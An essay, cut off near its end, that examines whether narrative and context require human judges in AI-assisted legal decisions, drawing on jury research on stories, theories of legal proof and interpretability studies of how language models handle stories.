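# Context, Narrative and Human Judgement in AI-Assisted Legal Decisions

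## The argument, and the decisions and systems it concerns

AI-assisted legal decisions are decisions about a particular person's rights, duties or punishment in which software does some of the work. Examples include a court setting bail or a prison term, or a welfare office stopping a payment. Lawyers use the term adjudication for finding the facts of one person's case, applying the law to them and fixing the outcome. Judges do the part the public sees, but officials do much more of it, mostly working from a file and in a hurry. Courts and agencies now use software to score people, summarise papers and draft text, and some agencies have let it decide cases without an official looking at them.

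A common objection to using AI in legal decisions is that every case has its own story and circumstances, that software cannot grasp them, and that a human must therefore judge. Public bodies tend to agree, at least in their official statements. HMCTS (2026), the courts service of England and Wales, promises in its plan for adopting AI that human judgment "stays central". But the objection combines claims about law, machines and people, and some of these could be true while others are false.

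### The four tasks in deciding a case

Whoever decides a case has to find the facts, apply the law, choose an outcome and give reasons.

Finding the facts means working out what happened, and often whom to believe. In *AI, Judges and Judgement*, Buckland draws on his time as a part-time criminal judge in England and takes King Solomon as his model. Two women claimed the same child, Solomon proposed to cut it in half, and the woman who gave up her claim to save it showed herself to be the mother. Solomon had no rule of law for interpreting the women's answers, and Buckland reads his decision as a judgement of credibility that rested on a shared understanding of human emotions.

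Applying the law means deciding whether the facts fall under a rule. Finding the facts and applying the law overlap more than the textbook division suggests. D'Amato (1977), in *Can/Should Computers Replace Judges?*, pointed out that whether a driver was negligent is partly a question of fact and partly one of law, so anyone who gives questions of law to a computer has to decide who answers the mixed ones.

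The law often leaves a choice even then. A judge may pick a sentence within a range, or an official may waive a penalty. This authority to choose among several permitted outcomes is called discretion. The last step is to give reasons, so that the person knows why she lost and a court of appeal can check the reasoning.

In an invented case, a welfare office cuts a claimant's benefit because she missed three appointments. Her record contains only the three dates and the code "no contact". She says that her father was dying in a distant hospital, that the phone company had cut off her phone, and that she had told a receptionist at the office. The rules in this case allow the penalty unless she had a good reason, and they let an official reduce it. Whether she spoke to the receptionist is a question of fact. Whether a dying father excuses all three absences is mostly a question of law, and how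 much to cut her benefit is a matter of discretion. If her account is true, the code "no contact" is also wrong, and neither a person nor a machine could discover that from the record alone.

### Four kinds of system, and what each would receive of her case

The oldest kind of system consists of coded rules. Programmers write a legal rule as instructions, and the software applies them to entries in fixed fields and returns the result, usually a yes, a no or a sum of money. An early example was TAXMAN, a 1970s program that covered the tax treatment of corporate reorganisations in the United States. According to D'Amato, it gave a yes-or-no answer on whether a given reorganisation fell within the tax code.

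Writing a rule as code requires interpreting it. Buckland cites an experiment in which programmers automated speed limit enforcement, and their programs issued very different numbers of tickets from the same data. He also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported. The code calculated debts as if people earned their yearly income evenly, so it produced wrong debts for people with irregular work, who then had to prove that they owed nothing.

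A coded rule would receive only the three dates and the code from the invented claimant's case. The designers may have included a field for "good reason", but someone has to fill it in. If it is left empty, the system assumes there was no good reason and applies the penalty.

A risk score is a number that software computes from fixed data about a person to estimate how often people with the same data do something, such as reoffend. American judges use one called COMPAS in bail and sentencing decisions. A score for the claimant might draw on her age, the length of her claim and how many appointments she has missed, and it might estimate that 70% of such claimants miss the next one too. That estimate could be accurate, and an office might sensibly use it to decide who gets a reminder, but it doesn't show whether she had a good reason for the absences already on file.

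Outcome predictors also produce a number, but theirs estimates how a judge or tribunal would decide a case, given how earlier cases went. In *The impact of data-driven legal technologies*, McBride traces the use of machine learning for this purpose to 1974 and notes that very few commercial products offer it even now.

D'Amato sketched how one might work. Researchers read the reported cases and enter the facts of each, with +1 if the plaintiff won and −1 if the defendant did. The computer then runs a multiple regression, a statistical method that measures how strongly each fact is associated with each result. A lawyer types in the facts of a new case and gets a figure such as 0.476 or −0.77. The sign shows who wins, and the distance from zero shows how strongly existing law favours that side.

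People do a lot of the work before the computer starts. They have to establish the facts and leave out the irrelevant ones. Otherwise, in D'Amato's example, the program may find that parties with a certain number of letters in their names tend to win. The claimant's adviser could enter that her father was dying and her phone was dead, and her number would rise if past tribunals had excused people in her position. Whether she really told the receptionist would be entered as a fact that somebody else had already settled or only hoped to prove.

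A large language model is a system that developers train on text to predict the next word, and then train further to follow instructions. It takes in text and produces text, which makes it useful for many tasks that support a decision. *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026) lists the uses that courts in England and Wales have tried: summaries, transcription, redaction, chronologies, document analysis and rewriting in accessible language. A model can also draft text. According to Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026), the English judge Colin Birss used ChatGPT for part of a judgment in 2023, on a point where he already knew the answer and could tell whether the text was acceptable.

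This is the only kind of system here that could take in the claimant's letter as she wrote it, including the order in which she mentions the hospital, the phone and the receptionist and how she connects them. It could return a chronology, a draft decision and a page of reasons. But someone has to supply the letter. Given only the record, the model would probably produce a fluent page about three dates and a lack of contact. Someone also has to check the claimant's account with the receptionist, because the letter alone doesn't prove it.

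An office can also combine these systems, using a coded rule to trigger the penalty and a language model to write to the claimant. She would then receive a considerate letter, perhaps expressing regret for her difficulties, about a decision based entirely on the dates and the code.

### The argument in six premises

The case for human judgement seldom appears whole. Put together from the speeches and legal writing in which its parts turn up, it runs like this:

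1. A right decision needs the story of the case, a narrative that links events in time by causes and by people's aims.
2. It needs the context, meaning the circumstances that bear on the right outcome, and nobody can list these in advance.
3. It must judge the person and not the class of people who resemble her.
4. It needs discretion, a hearing, and reasons from someone who is answerable for the result.
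5. Automated systems lack these things.
6. A human in the loop, a person who must take part before a system's output takes effect, supplies them.

Therefore a human must judge, or at least take part. ("Context" here has nothing to do with a language model's "context window", which is the amount of text that it can take in at once.)

Premises 1 to 4 are claims about what good adjudication requires, and they may hold for some decisions and not for others. It seems hard to deny that the invented claimant needs a story, because without the hospital the three dates look like indifference. Other cases depend less on a story. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, a lecture he gave as head of civil justice in England and Wales, Vos (2026) relays the view of a group of French academics that setting personal injury damages is largely mechanical once a machine has all the recent decisions.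 D'Amato wanted to start with disputes over which court should hear a case and which state's law applies, because he thought most people would prefer a cheap, prompt answer to a right one in that area.

Premise 3 has stronger support in legal principle, at least in criminal cases. Buckland holds that prosecutions should rest on facts about the individual, and that correlations in data about similar people cannot replace those facts. This objection applies to a COMPAS score even when the score is accurate.

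Premise 5 is a single factual claim about very different systems. A coded rule receives almost none of the claimant's story, while a language model may receive all of it. Whether the model understands the story is a separate, harder question.

Premise 6 gets the least attention, although the conclusion depends on it. Premises 1 to 5 could all be true and a human reviewer might still add nothing. An official who has two minutes to look at the same three dates is no better able to decide than the software. The judiciary of England and Wales relies on this premise in its position statement of October 2026, which, as Rose reports, requires the responsible judge to review, verify and approve every AI output.

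Older writers attached conditions to the use of computers in decisions. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, thought programs were safer with a manager who understood the basis of their decisions and remained able and willing to override them. D'Amato suggested that a higher court might re-examine only the close cases, those that the computer scored between −0.05 and 0.05. That filter would fail the invented claimant, because her case isn't close on the record alone and so no human would look at it.

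Critics have emphasized different premises as the systems changed. They objected to coded rules because no programmer can foresee every circumstance (premise 2). Risk scores come from data about other people, so critics objected to judging a person by the group she belongs to (premise 3). Language models, which spread into legal products after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, weaken the older complaint about fixed fields because they accept free text and can write reasons. The dispute is now about whether they understand their input, whether anyone is accountable for their output, and, since Posner and Saran's experiments with a language model in the role of judge, whether they would ever bend a rule out of sympathy. This order is only approximate. In the 1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote DOCTOR, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by repeating people's own words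 back to them. His secretary, who had watched him build it, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone.

### "Cannot" and "should not"

Weizenbaum came to think that there were tasks people ought never to give to computers. The claim that machines cannot decide cases well is easily confused with the claim that they should not decide them even if they could. Buchanan summarised Weizenbaum's 1976 book as arguing that it is wrong to set computers to deal with human affairs, because computers can never fully understand human problems and it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons. In this version the moral claim depends on the factual one, so the argument fails if computers improve enough.

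Weizenbaum's own position was less vulnerable to advances in software. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied that he had put any limit on a computer's intelligence, and he rejected impossibility arguments that rest "entirely on the grounds of our present ignorance". He thought a machine's intelligence would stay alien to some human concerns, because it would not learn about the world as people do. But his objection to machine psychotherapy did not depend on how well the software worked. He opposed it even if patients came out "cured", because it would teach them to regard themselves as objects.

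D'Amato drew a clearer line between the claim that computers cannot decide cases well and the claim that they should not decide them. He assumed that the law settles every case and that a computer can apply it without error, then asked what society would lose. His list includes a common law that stops developing, a sense of dehumanisation, and bizarre results from a machine with no empathy. The last item relies on the claim that computers cannot decide well, which he had assumed to be false, because a bizarre result is a bad decision.

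The claim that machines cannot judge may mean that they reach wrong outcomes, which people can test. McBride instead means that the statistical processes that produce a system's text have nothing to do with legal reasoning, however good the text looks. That could be true even if a machine matched judges on every outcome. The law professor Eugene Volokh thinks the process should not matter. He argues in Axios' *Can judging be automated?* (2018) that if a panel of people rates a computer's opinions as highly as a human judge's or higher, it becomes hard to say why anyone should prefer the judge who does worse work. Volokh's challenge seems the right one to put to anyone who thinks machines should not judge, however well they do it, because that person has to accept some worse decisions to have a human make them.

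Senior English judges have begun to make this kind of argument. In a passage that Local Government Lawyer reproduces, Birss imagines an AI that takes in far more data than a normal judge and might make better decisions. Vos expects machines to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do, but says there are some decisions they should never make. He gives five reasons why humans will remain important to justice, none of which is that machines would get the answer wrong. Two of the reasons are that people need time and human help to accept a decision, and that justice depends on public confidence as much as on outcomes.

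They disagree about exceptions. The retired Supreme Court justice Jonathan Sumption allows AI to manage and summarise information but says, in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, that it should never replace humans in judging. Vos would let people give up a human judge if they gave fully informed consent and legislation had been passed first. He also treats a government's decision differently from a court's, because the court is the citizen's last chance to challenge the government. Under that distinction, a machine could impose the invented claimant's penalty as long as a human judge heard her final appeal.

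This scheme relies heavily on consent. Vos predicts that parties will soon agree to machine decisions automatically, because these are so much faster and cheaper. But it is not obvious how freely a claimant who has lost part of her income would agree if she could have a machine's decision this week or a judge's next year.

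## How fact-finders turn evidence into a story

Premise 1 of the argument is that a right decision needs the story of the case, meaning events linked by causes and by people's aims. Lawyers use "narrative" more loosely, and Stern complains in *Narrative in the Legal Text* that legal scholars often write it when they mean an image, a conception or an ideology.

The welfare office's record of the invented claimant is only a chronology, with three dates in order and a code beside them. If someone adds that the office couldn't reach her because the phone company had cut off her phone, the record becomes a causal model, much like an engineer's understanding of a faulty circuit. It still doesn't include what anyone wanted. It becomes a narrative when it includes that she stayed at the hospital to be with her dying father and believed that telling the receptionist was enough.

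Andresani and Ward's *Arguments and Stories in Legal Reasoning* treats arguments as a way to justify a conclusion and stories as a way to explain why people acted as they did. "A dying parent is a good reason for absence, so the office must lift the penalty" is an argument, and the absent person's story supplies one of its premises. According to Stern, written judgments recount what happened between the parties to support a legal conclusion, so they have little of a novel's suspense.

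### The story model

In the 1980s, the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed the best-known theory of how fact-finders use stories by studying jurors. Jurors hear evidence out of order and with gaps, and one witness's statement may mean little until another has testified. Pennington and Hastie (1987) argue in *Explanation-Based Decision Making* that, to deal with this, jurors construct a summary of what happened and decide from it rather than from the evidence itself.

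To build the summary, a juror combines the evidence with what she knows about similar events and what she expects a story to contain. Pennington and Hastie call these expectations an episode schema. In this schema, an event gives a person a goal, the goal leads to actions, and the actions have consequences. Each part can itself be a smaller episode. When prosecutors tried the former football star O.J. Simpson for murdering his ex-wife and Ronald Goldman, their main episode began with a troubled marriage and a day of provocations, which led to a decision to kill and a stabbing. It contained a smaller episode about what he did next. In their account, he fled home to hide evidence and collided with an air conditioner on the way.

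The juror also has to learn what the possible verdicts mean. She usually hears the definitions once, at the end of the trial, in abstract language. Pennington and Hastie think she stores each verdict as a list of features covering who did it, their state of mind, the circumstances and their actions. She then looks for the verdict that best matches her story. In a self-defence case she may have to decide whether "pinned against a wall" counts as "unable to escape". If her story doesn't satisfy every required feature beyond reasonable doubt, she should default to not guilty.

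A juror can often make more than one story from the same evidence. The clearest account of how she picks one comes from Hastie and Pennington, in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*. They name two tests for accepting a story:

- Coverage is the extent to which the story accounts for the evidence the juror heard.
- Coherence combines consistency (the story contradicts neither itself nor evidence she believes), plausibility (it fits what she knows about how the world usually works) and completeness (it has all the parts she expects, including motives).

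A fact-finder's confidence depends partly on uniqueness, because a second coherent story makes either one harder to believe. It also depends on goodness of fit, which is how closely the story matches the features of the verdict.

Jurors differ in how plausible they find the same story. The defence in the Simpson trial suggested that a racist detective had planted evidence. In *What's the story?*, Hastie (2008) hypothesises that Black Americans found this story easier to construct and believe than white Americans did, because many more of them had experienced police misconduct or knew people who had.

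### What the experiments found

Pennington and Hastie (1986), in *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making*, showed people from jury pools a filmed re-enactment of a murder trial, asked each for a verdict and interviewed them about their reasoning. The participants summarized the evidence as stories, and those who reached different verdicts had built different stories. They did not differ in how they understood the verdicts, which suggests that they disagreed about what happened, not about the law. Alaska's Geophysical Institute, in a popular account of the research, reports that 45% of the events people mentioned in explaining their verdicts had never come up in the courtroom.

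The interviews may have prompted people to produce stories that they hadn't used to reach their verdicts. So in another study the researchers waited until participants had decided, then showed them sentences and asked which ones had been in the evidence. People were more likely to "recognise" sentences from the story that went with their own verdict, including sentences they had never heard. They had therefore probably built the stories without prompting. But they could still have chosen a verdict first and then found a story to justify it.

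To test whether stories cause verdicts, Pennington and Hastie changed how easy each side's story was to build and left the evidence alone. They reduced a real murder trial to 100 sentences, 50 for the prosecution and 50 for the defence, and played a recording to 130 college students, who had to choose between murder and not guilty. In "story order" a side's sentences followed the sequence of the original events. In "witness order" they followed the sequence in which witnesses had given them at the real trial. The prosecution always went first. The percentages of students who chose "guilty" were:

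| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

When both sides used witness order, 63% of the students convicted. Rearranging the defence's 50 sentences halved that figure. The groups had only about 32 students each, so the percentages are rough, and the students did not deliberate as a jury would. Still, a 47-point difference between the highest and lowest conviction rates is hard to explain unless the ease of building a story affects the verdict. In a later experiment, Pennington and Hastie found that people remembered the evidence equally well whatever the order, which suggests that memory does not explain the effect.

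One result fits the model less well. Students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the others, whichever verdict they chose. Pennington and Hastie hadn't predicted this, and they take it as a sign that the strength of the alternative story matters. But if a second coherent story lowers confidence, these students should have been less confident.

Later work extended the model to civil cases. Hastie describes a study in which twenty students read a case about whether a company should pay punitive damages and thought aloud as they decided. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, three organised their thinking around the legal requirements, and the researchers couldn't classify the other two. All the defendants were corporations, and "corporate greed" was the motive students most often supplied to explain a verdict against them. Only one of the twenty fully considered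 every requirement in the judge's instructions.

There is much less evidence about professional fact-finders. Hastie and Pennington, in *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*, report a pilot study in which four judges responded to two of the mock trials. The judges built stories too, but they knew which facts would matter legally and looked for them from the start. They also spent more time on whether to believe the witnesses. They often decided by comparing the story with a remembered case, treating a killing, for example, as "a typical barroom brawl situation". A sample of four judges can't establish much, and none of these experiments tested officials who work from a file. Hastie and Pennington say that only further studies can show how far the model applies outside criminal trials.

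### Probabilities and explanations

The story model describes how people reach verdicts but not what would justify a verdict, which legal theorists disagree about. Griffin (2013), in *Narrative, Truth, and Trial*, notes that American evidence law uses probability to define relevance, since evidence is relevant if it makes a fact more or less probable. The most exact version of this view is Bayesian updating, in which the fact-finder starts with a probability and revises it with each piece of evidence.

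Suppose an official thinks there is a 25% chance that the invented claimant told the receptionist about her father, which is odds of 1 to 3. He then finds her name in the front-desk diary for the day before her first missed appointment. He guesses that the diary would contain such an entry 60% of the time if she had told the receptionist and 10% of the time if she hadn't, since people come to the desk for other reasons. The entry is six times as likely if her account is true, so he uses Bayes' rule and multiplies the odds by six. This gives 6 to 3, or 2 to 1, and raises the probability to about 67%.

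The hard part of the calculation is estimating how much each piece of evidence should change the odds. Suppose a second clerk now says that she remembers the visit. Her memory might triple the odds again if it were independent of the diary, but it adds much less if she looked at the diary before she spoke. To find the right multiplier, the official needs something like a story of how each piece of evidence came to exist and whether one led to the other.

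People don't seem to use Bayesian updating when they judge a whole case. In later experiments by Pennington and Hastie, people who gave a single judgement at the end behaved as the story model predicts instead. A court therefore can't assume that its fact-finders already reason in a Bayesian way, though this doesn't refute the Bayesian theory as an account of how people ought to reason.

The law professors Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo offer an account of proof, known as relative plausibility, that stays closer to what jurors do. They argue that fact-finders compare the parties' explanations and choose the one that best accounts for the evidence. In their view, an explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, explains more facts and more kinds of facts, fits background beliefs and needs fewer special assumptions. In Allen's version, fact-finders in a criminal case decide whether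 there is a plausible story of guilt and no plausible alternative.

Griffin illustrates the difference with the trial of Mark Jensen, whose wife Julie died of poisoning in Wisconsin in 1998. Shortly before her death, she gave a neighbour a sealed letter in which she wrote that she feared for her life and that her husband should be the "first suspect". A Bayesian juror would ask how much the letter raised the probability of murder. On Allen and Pardo's account, jurors ask whether murder or suicide better explains the letter together with everything else: her long-term depression, his affair, and the searches about poisoning on the family computer. The defence argued that Julie, in despair over the affair, had killed herself and written the letter to frame her husband.

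Relative plausibility is weakened by Allen's deliberate choice to leave "plausible" undefined. Urbaniak (2017), in *Reconciling Bayesian Epistemology and Narration-based Approaches to Judiciary Fact-finding*, tries to fix this by stating the tests for a good story in probabilities. He starts with two high thresholds. A claim that reaches the higher one, *a*, is acceptable without further argument, and one that reaches the lower, *s*, is strongly plausible. He also sets two matching low thresholds, so that a claim below *r* = 1 − *s* counts as rejected and one below *n* = 1 − *a* is negligible.

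The prosecution's story explains the evidence if, assuming the story is true, each item is strongly plausible, with a probability of at least *s*. The story may also give grounds for excluding an item. Urbaniak sets a lower standard for the defence, because it may only want to rebut the accusation. The defence has to address only the items that support a story of guilt, and each of these needs a probability of just *r*.

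He defines two ways a story can be incomplete. Evidence is missing if the story and the existing evidence make it strongly plausible that the court would have some further item, such as a breathalyser result in a drink-driving case, but the court doesn't have it. A story has a gap if it should choose between several claims but doesn't, for example by leaving out how the attacker struck.

To justify a conviction, the prosecution's story must have no gaps or missing evidence. It must be more than strongly plausible and at least as probable as any other story of guilt. It must also be resilient, meaning there is no real chance that further evidence will turn up and overturn it. Even then, a defence story without gaps blocks the conviction if its probability reaches *r*. If a court set *s* at 0.95, the defence story would need only a 5% probability to block the conviction.

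Urbaniak applies his scheme to the gatecrasher puzzle, a thought experiment about convicting someone on statistics alone. The scheme shows that a theorist can take stories seriously and still use probabilities, and it makes vague complaints such as "something is missing here" definite. But someone still has to supply the numbers. If an official has no idea whether the receptionist would normally have written down a visit, he can't use the formula for missing evidence to work out what an empty diary means.

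### How a coherent story goes wrong

In the story model, jurors check whether a story fits the evidence, is consistent and fits what they already believe. They can't check it against the events themselves, so a story can do well on every test and still be false. The welfare file shows how easily this happens. "She couldn't be bothered to come" explains all three dates and the code "no contact". It contradicts nothing in the file and fits what many officials believe about claimants, and they have no other explanation to compare it with until somebody asks her.

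Griffin's main complaint is that stories persuade by their form. The rules of evidence deliberately leave gaps in what jurors hear, and jurors fill them from familiar plots. They also expect every detail to matter and the ending to resolve the story. Stern cites a similar argument by the philosopher David Velleman that a satisfying conclusion can persuade us that a story has explained more than it has. In the Jensen trial, one juror called the letter a "clear road map" to conviction. Griffin accepts that murder may well be the most plausible story, but she doubts that the prosecution proved it beyond reasonable doubt. She suspects that a dominant narrative hid how inconclusive some of the evidence was.

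Fact-finders can also change their view of the evidence to suit the story they favour. Psychologists call this a coherence shift. When they ask people to rate pieces of evidence before and after deciding a case, people revise their ratings to fit the verdict. Dan Simon, a legal scholar who studied the effect with the psychologist Keith Holyoak, describes an unconscious process that makes hard decisions easy "by amplifying one alternative and deflating the other", in words that Griffin quotes.

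Some revision of this kind is reasonable. An official who learns that the claimant's phone was dead should give less weight to "no contact", because the dead phone could explain it. Revision becomes a problem when the verdict, rather than new evidence, changes the ratings. A fact-finder may then look back on a close case and believe it was never close, so her certainty is a poor measure of how strong the evidence was.

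Hastie and Pennington conclude that a consistent and plausible story leads jurors to give too little weight to whether the witnesses behind it are credible. Jurors also use stories to interpret the law, sometimes badly. When told that a person claiming self-defence must "exhaust all means to avoid combat", many jurors imagined what the defendant should have done and decided that he should never have been at the scene, which the rule doesn't require. Jurors are also less likely to convict someone of kidnapping when the case doesn't involve a stolen child and a ransom note.

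Hastie describes research by McKenzie, Lee and Chen in which mock jurors convicted more often after hearing a weak defence story than after hearing none. Jurors might reasonably infer that the defence had nothing better to offer, but a defendant's story may also be weak because he is inarticulate or because what really happened is dull.

Warnings may help a little. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022) mentions a study in which warning decision makers that first impressions might over-persuade them somewhat reduced the effect. Griffin wants judges to explain the risks of stories openly to jurors before they hear prejudicial material, because she doubts that people can set evidence aside once it has become part of a story.

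### The case for stories all the same

Fact-finders would not calculate well even without stories. In *Human Information Processing and Adjudication*, Saks and Kidd compare the usual objections to explicit calculation at trial with research showing that unaided human judgement has its own biases. The practical comparison is between careful and careless use of stories.

Careful use of stories can reveal what the evidence lacks. A juror who expects a story to contain a motive will notice when nobody has offered one. The same expectation could help the welfare official. He supplied the stock motive "she couldn't be bothered" himself, and if he sees that the file contains no evidence for it, he has a reason to write to her. But the expectation can also lead him to fill the gap without noticing. The experiments don't show which is more common, though the interview study suggests that people fill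 gaps readily.

 

Rival stories give better protection. Once the defence in the Jensen case had offered suicide as an explanation, jurors could ask which story each piece of evidence fitted better, and they deliberated for thirty-two hours. Griffin thinks fact-finders reason in this way, using narrative to form hypotheses and a rougher sort of probability analysis to test them against each other. Jurors with different backgrounds may also read the same evidence differently and have to defend their readings aloud. Griffin also cites Simon's view that truthful evidence is more likely than untruthful evidence to make a good narrative. If so, coherence is some evidence of truth, but weak evidence when both sides have had time to prepare.

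Most of this protection depends on an opponent, or at least a colleague who disagrees, and an official working alone from a file has neither. Only the claimant is likely to offer a rival story, so whether the office asks for her account may matter more than how well the official reasons afterwards.

### Accuracy, meaning and blame

Stories can also influence a verdict in ways that have little to do with establishing what happened. When prosecutors charged Johnny Lynn Old Chief with possessing a gun as a convicted felon, he offered to admit the earlier conviction so that jurors wouldn't hear that it was for a violent assault. The US Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that courts could make the prosecution accept the admission. The details would have added nothing to the proof that he was a felon, and they would have turned the jury against him. But the Court also said that prosecutors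 may generally use evidence to persuade jurors that a guilty verdict would be "morally reasonable", as well as to prove each element of the crime.

The two parts of the opinion deal with different uses of narrative. Jurors who heard a story about Old Chief's violent past would have learned what sort of man he was, and so how to feel about convicting him. But the story would mostly have distracted them from deciding accurately whether he had the gun, which was the one disputed point.

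But blame often depends on facts that only a story can convey. Pennington and Hastie observe that the features of criminal verdicts correspond closely to the parts of an episode, because the law defines many crimes by what a person intended as well as what she did. Griffin makes the same connection when criticizing narrative, arguing that fact-finders rely on it most heavily when they judge someone's state of mind, so its faults do the most damage there.

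Premise 1 is therefore strongest where a rule depends on people's reasons, and much weaker where it depends on a date or a sum of money. The penalty rule in the invented case asks whether the claimant had a good reason, and an official can't apply it without some account of what she was trying to do. He still has to check the front-desk diary to find out whether her account is true.

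## Whether language models understand stories

A language model given the invented claimant's letter can put the hospital, the dead phone and the receptionist in chronological order. This seems to be a counterexample to premise 5, which holds that automated systems lack the story of a case. Defenders of the premise usually reply that the model has produced a story without understanding it. But "understanding" a story can mean several things, and the relevant evidence differs for each.

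One claim is just that a model can correctly answer questions about stories, identify contradictions in them and suggest plausible motives. Researchers can test this with questions whose answers they already know, provided that surface clues such as repeated words don't give the answers away.

Another claim is that the model represents the story internally. A model computes long lists of numbers while it processes a text, and these might encode where the claimant is, what she knows and what she wants. Correct answers don't prove this, because the model's training data may have included similar questions. Researchers therefore train simple classifiers, called probes, to predict a particular fact about the story from these numbers. They can also disable part of the model and see what it then gets wrong.

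The most ambitious claim is that a language model understands a story as a person does, including what a hospital is and why someone would stay at a dying man's bedside. No experiment tests this directly, and people disagree about what would count as evidence.

### Text prediction and meaning

The main argument against this kind of understanding is that the models learn by predicting the next word. Meaning connects words to things outside the text, such as hospitals and fathers, but the training text contains only words. On this view, a model learns which words go together but never what they refer to, however much text it processes.

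Roshan Melwani, who interviewed refugees while working at a human rights law firm, applies the argument to asylum cases. If "fled" and "left" are almost equally likely at some point in a summary, a model may produce either one, though the choice could affect whether an official believes the applicant. He concludes that a model cannot understand the stakes of the words it produces. Paar (2026) also holds that machine and human intelligence differ in kind.

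The best reply is that a system may have to work out what a text is about to predict it well. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained a GPT-style model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board in the model's internal numbers, although they had never given it the board. Keeping track of the pieces helps predict which moves are legal. By the same reasoning, a model that predicts how a story continues would benefit from keeping track of where the characters are and what they want.

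This reply refutes the inference that a system trained to predict text can learn only which words go together, but it doesn't establish that any particular language model follows stories. Othello is also an unusually easy case, since the list of moves fixes the position of every piece, whereas a letter to a welfare office leaves out most of the claimant's life. Earlier research that de Langis and colleagues cite found that some language models struggled to keep track of people and objects through a narrative.

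Someone who thinks that meaning requires contact with the world will not be persuaded by the Othello result, because on this view the model can represent the board without knowing what a board is. It is hard to see which further experiment would settle the question, but for many legal tasks it may not matter. For example, an office that wants a correct chronology can check the one the model produces. The question matters more where the decision-maker is supposed to draw on shared human experience, as Buckland thinks Solomon did when he judged which woman was the mother.

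### Noticing that a story contradicts itself

In the story model, jurors accept a story partly because it is consistent, so it is reasonable to test whether language models notice contradictions. De Langis and colleagues borrowed a method from the psychology of reading, using pairs of short stories that are identical except for one passage. In one pair, Mary orders a cheeseburger near the end. The incoherent version describes her earlier as a vegetarian, while nothing in the coherent version conflicts with her order. Psychologists had written 18 of the pairs for experiments on human readers. The researchers added seven more, which they drafted with the language model Claude and revised with psychologists' advice.

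They gave the 25 pairs to six open models, whose internal numbers anyone can inspect. All six assigned the critical sentence a lower probability in the incoherent version. Probes that read the models' internal numbers at the end of that sentence identified the version with 80% to 96% accuracy, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50%. By the end of the story, the probes' accuracy had dropped to between 60% and 82%.

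The models did much worse when the researchers asked them directly. When asked to rate coherence from 1 to 7, one of the smaller models gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the contradictory ones 6.61. The best model's averages were 6.47 and 4.61. Asking for a true or false answer didn't fix the problem, and two "reasoning" models, which write out their thinking before they answer, didn't reliably do better. One of them flagged a man's exercising before and after his walks as a possible inconsistency.

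The gap between the probes and the ratings has two obvious explanations. The models may register the contradiction and then lose that information, which would fit the drop by the end of the story. Or the probes may have detected something other than contradiction. De Langis and colleagues point out that a vegetarian's cheeseburger is unexpected as well as contradictory, and that their stories can't be used to separate the two. The researchers also trained the probes on labelled examples and specified which sentence to examine. An official who asks a model whether an applicant's account is consistent has neither advantage and must rely on the model's rating, which was poor for the models tested.

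The models were also less sensitive to people acting against their established traits than to events that didn't fit the setting, such as a man putting on old jeans for a formal restaurant. This may be because a model can learn from its training text what people wear to restaurants, but Mary's diet exists only in her story. If so, this is a serious weakness for legal work, because training text may contain a great deal about why claimants generally miss appointments, but the official needs to know why this claimant missed theirs.

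The comparison with people is less secure. Human readers spent about 1.9 seconds on the critical sentence in stories about traits and 2.0 seconds in stories about settings. The difference wasn't significant, but the study that recorded those times wasn't designed to compare the two. The six models were also small or dated. The largest had 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), most came out in 2024, and none was a commercial model whose developer keeps its workings private.

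### Disabling the parts that respond to stories

An accurate probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) investigated this by looking for parts of three small models that respond to stories and then disabling those parts.

The researchers scored how story-like a text is, which they call narrativity, by averaging three ratings taken from the narrative theorist David Herman: agency (whether characters act and experience things), event sequencing, and world building. Using 13,530 short texts, they identified the model components that became more active as narrativity rose. Some were neurons, and others were "features", patterns that a separate program extracts from the model's internal numbers. They then disabled these components and compared the damage with that from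 disabling an equal number chosen at random.

Disabling the features made the models worse at predicting text, especially story-like text. The correlation between how story-like a text was and how much worse the predictions became was between 0.83 and 0.86, compared with roughly zero for random features. The models' writing changed too. When the researchers asked one model for a story about repairing a bicycle, it normally wrote about a rider who swerved to avoid a car and fell off. With the features tied to agency disabled, it wrote that repairing a bicycle takes patience and began to explain the steps.

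The team also tested whether two of the models could choose the right ending for a four-sentence story in English. Disabling the features lowered one model's accuracy by 9.1 percentage points more than random damage did, and the other's by 6.4 points more. Neither model's accuracy fell comparably on elementary science questions. So these models use something that matters specifically for stories, which a probe alone could not have shown. But most of the evidence concerns how story-like a text is, and an invented alibi can be as story-like as a true one.

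The results only partly fit Herman's theory. Disabling the agency features lowered the agency ratings most, and disabling the event features lowered the event ratings most. But the agency features mattered more for the sequence of events than the event features did, and the world-building features had no special effect on world building. According to automatically generated descriptions, some of the chosen features respond to punctuation and the ends of sentences. Liu and colleagues also admit to a circularity. They wanted to know whether narrative representations help a model make sense of things, but they measured sense-making with tasks about narratives.

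### What larger models change

A test of larger commercial models suggests that language models are not inherently bad with stories, despite the cheeseburger experiment. In *When Models Know More Than They Say*, McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026) gave models a very short story and asked them to score twenty others by how closely they paralleled it. Two stories counted as parallel if they illustrated the same proverb, even when they had nothing else in common. In one pair, a business owner doesn't regret her early struggles, and a village presenter called Lily grows stronger with each obstacle.

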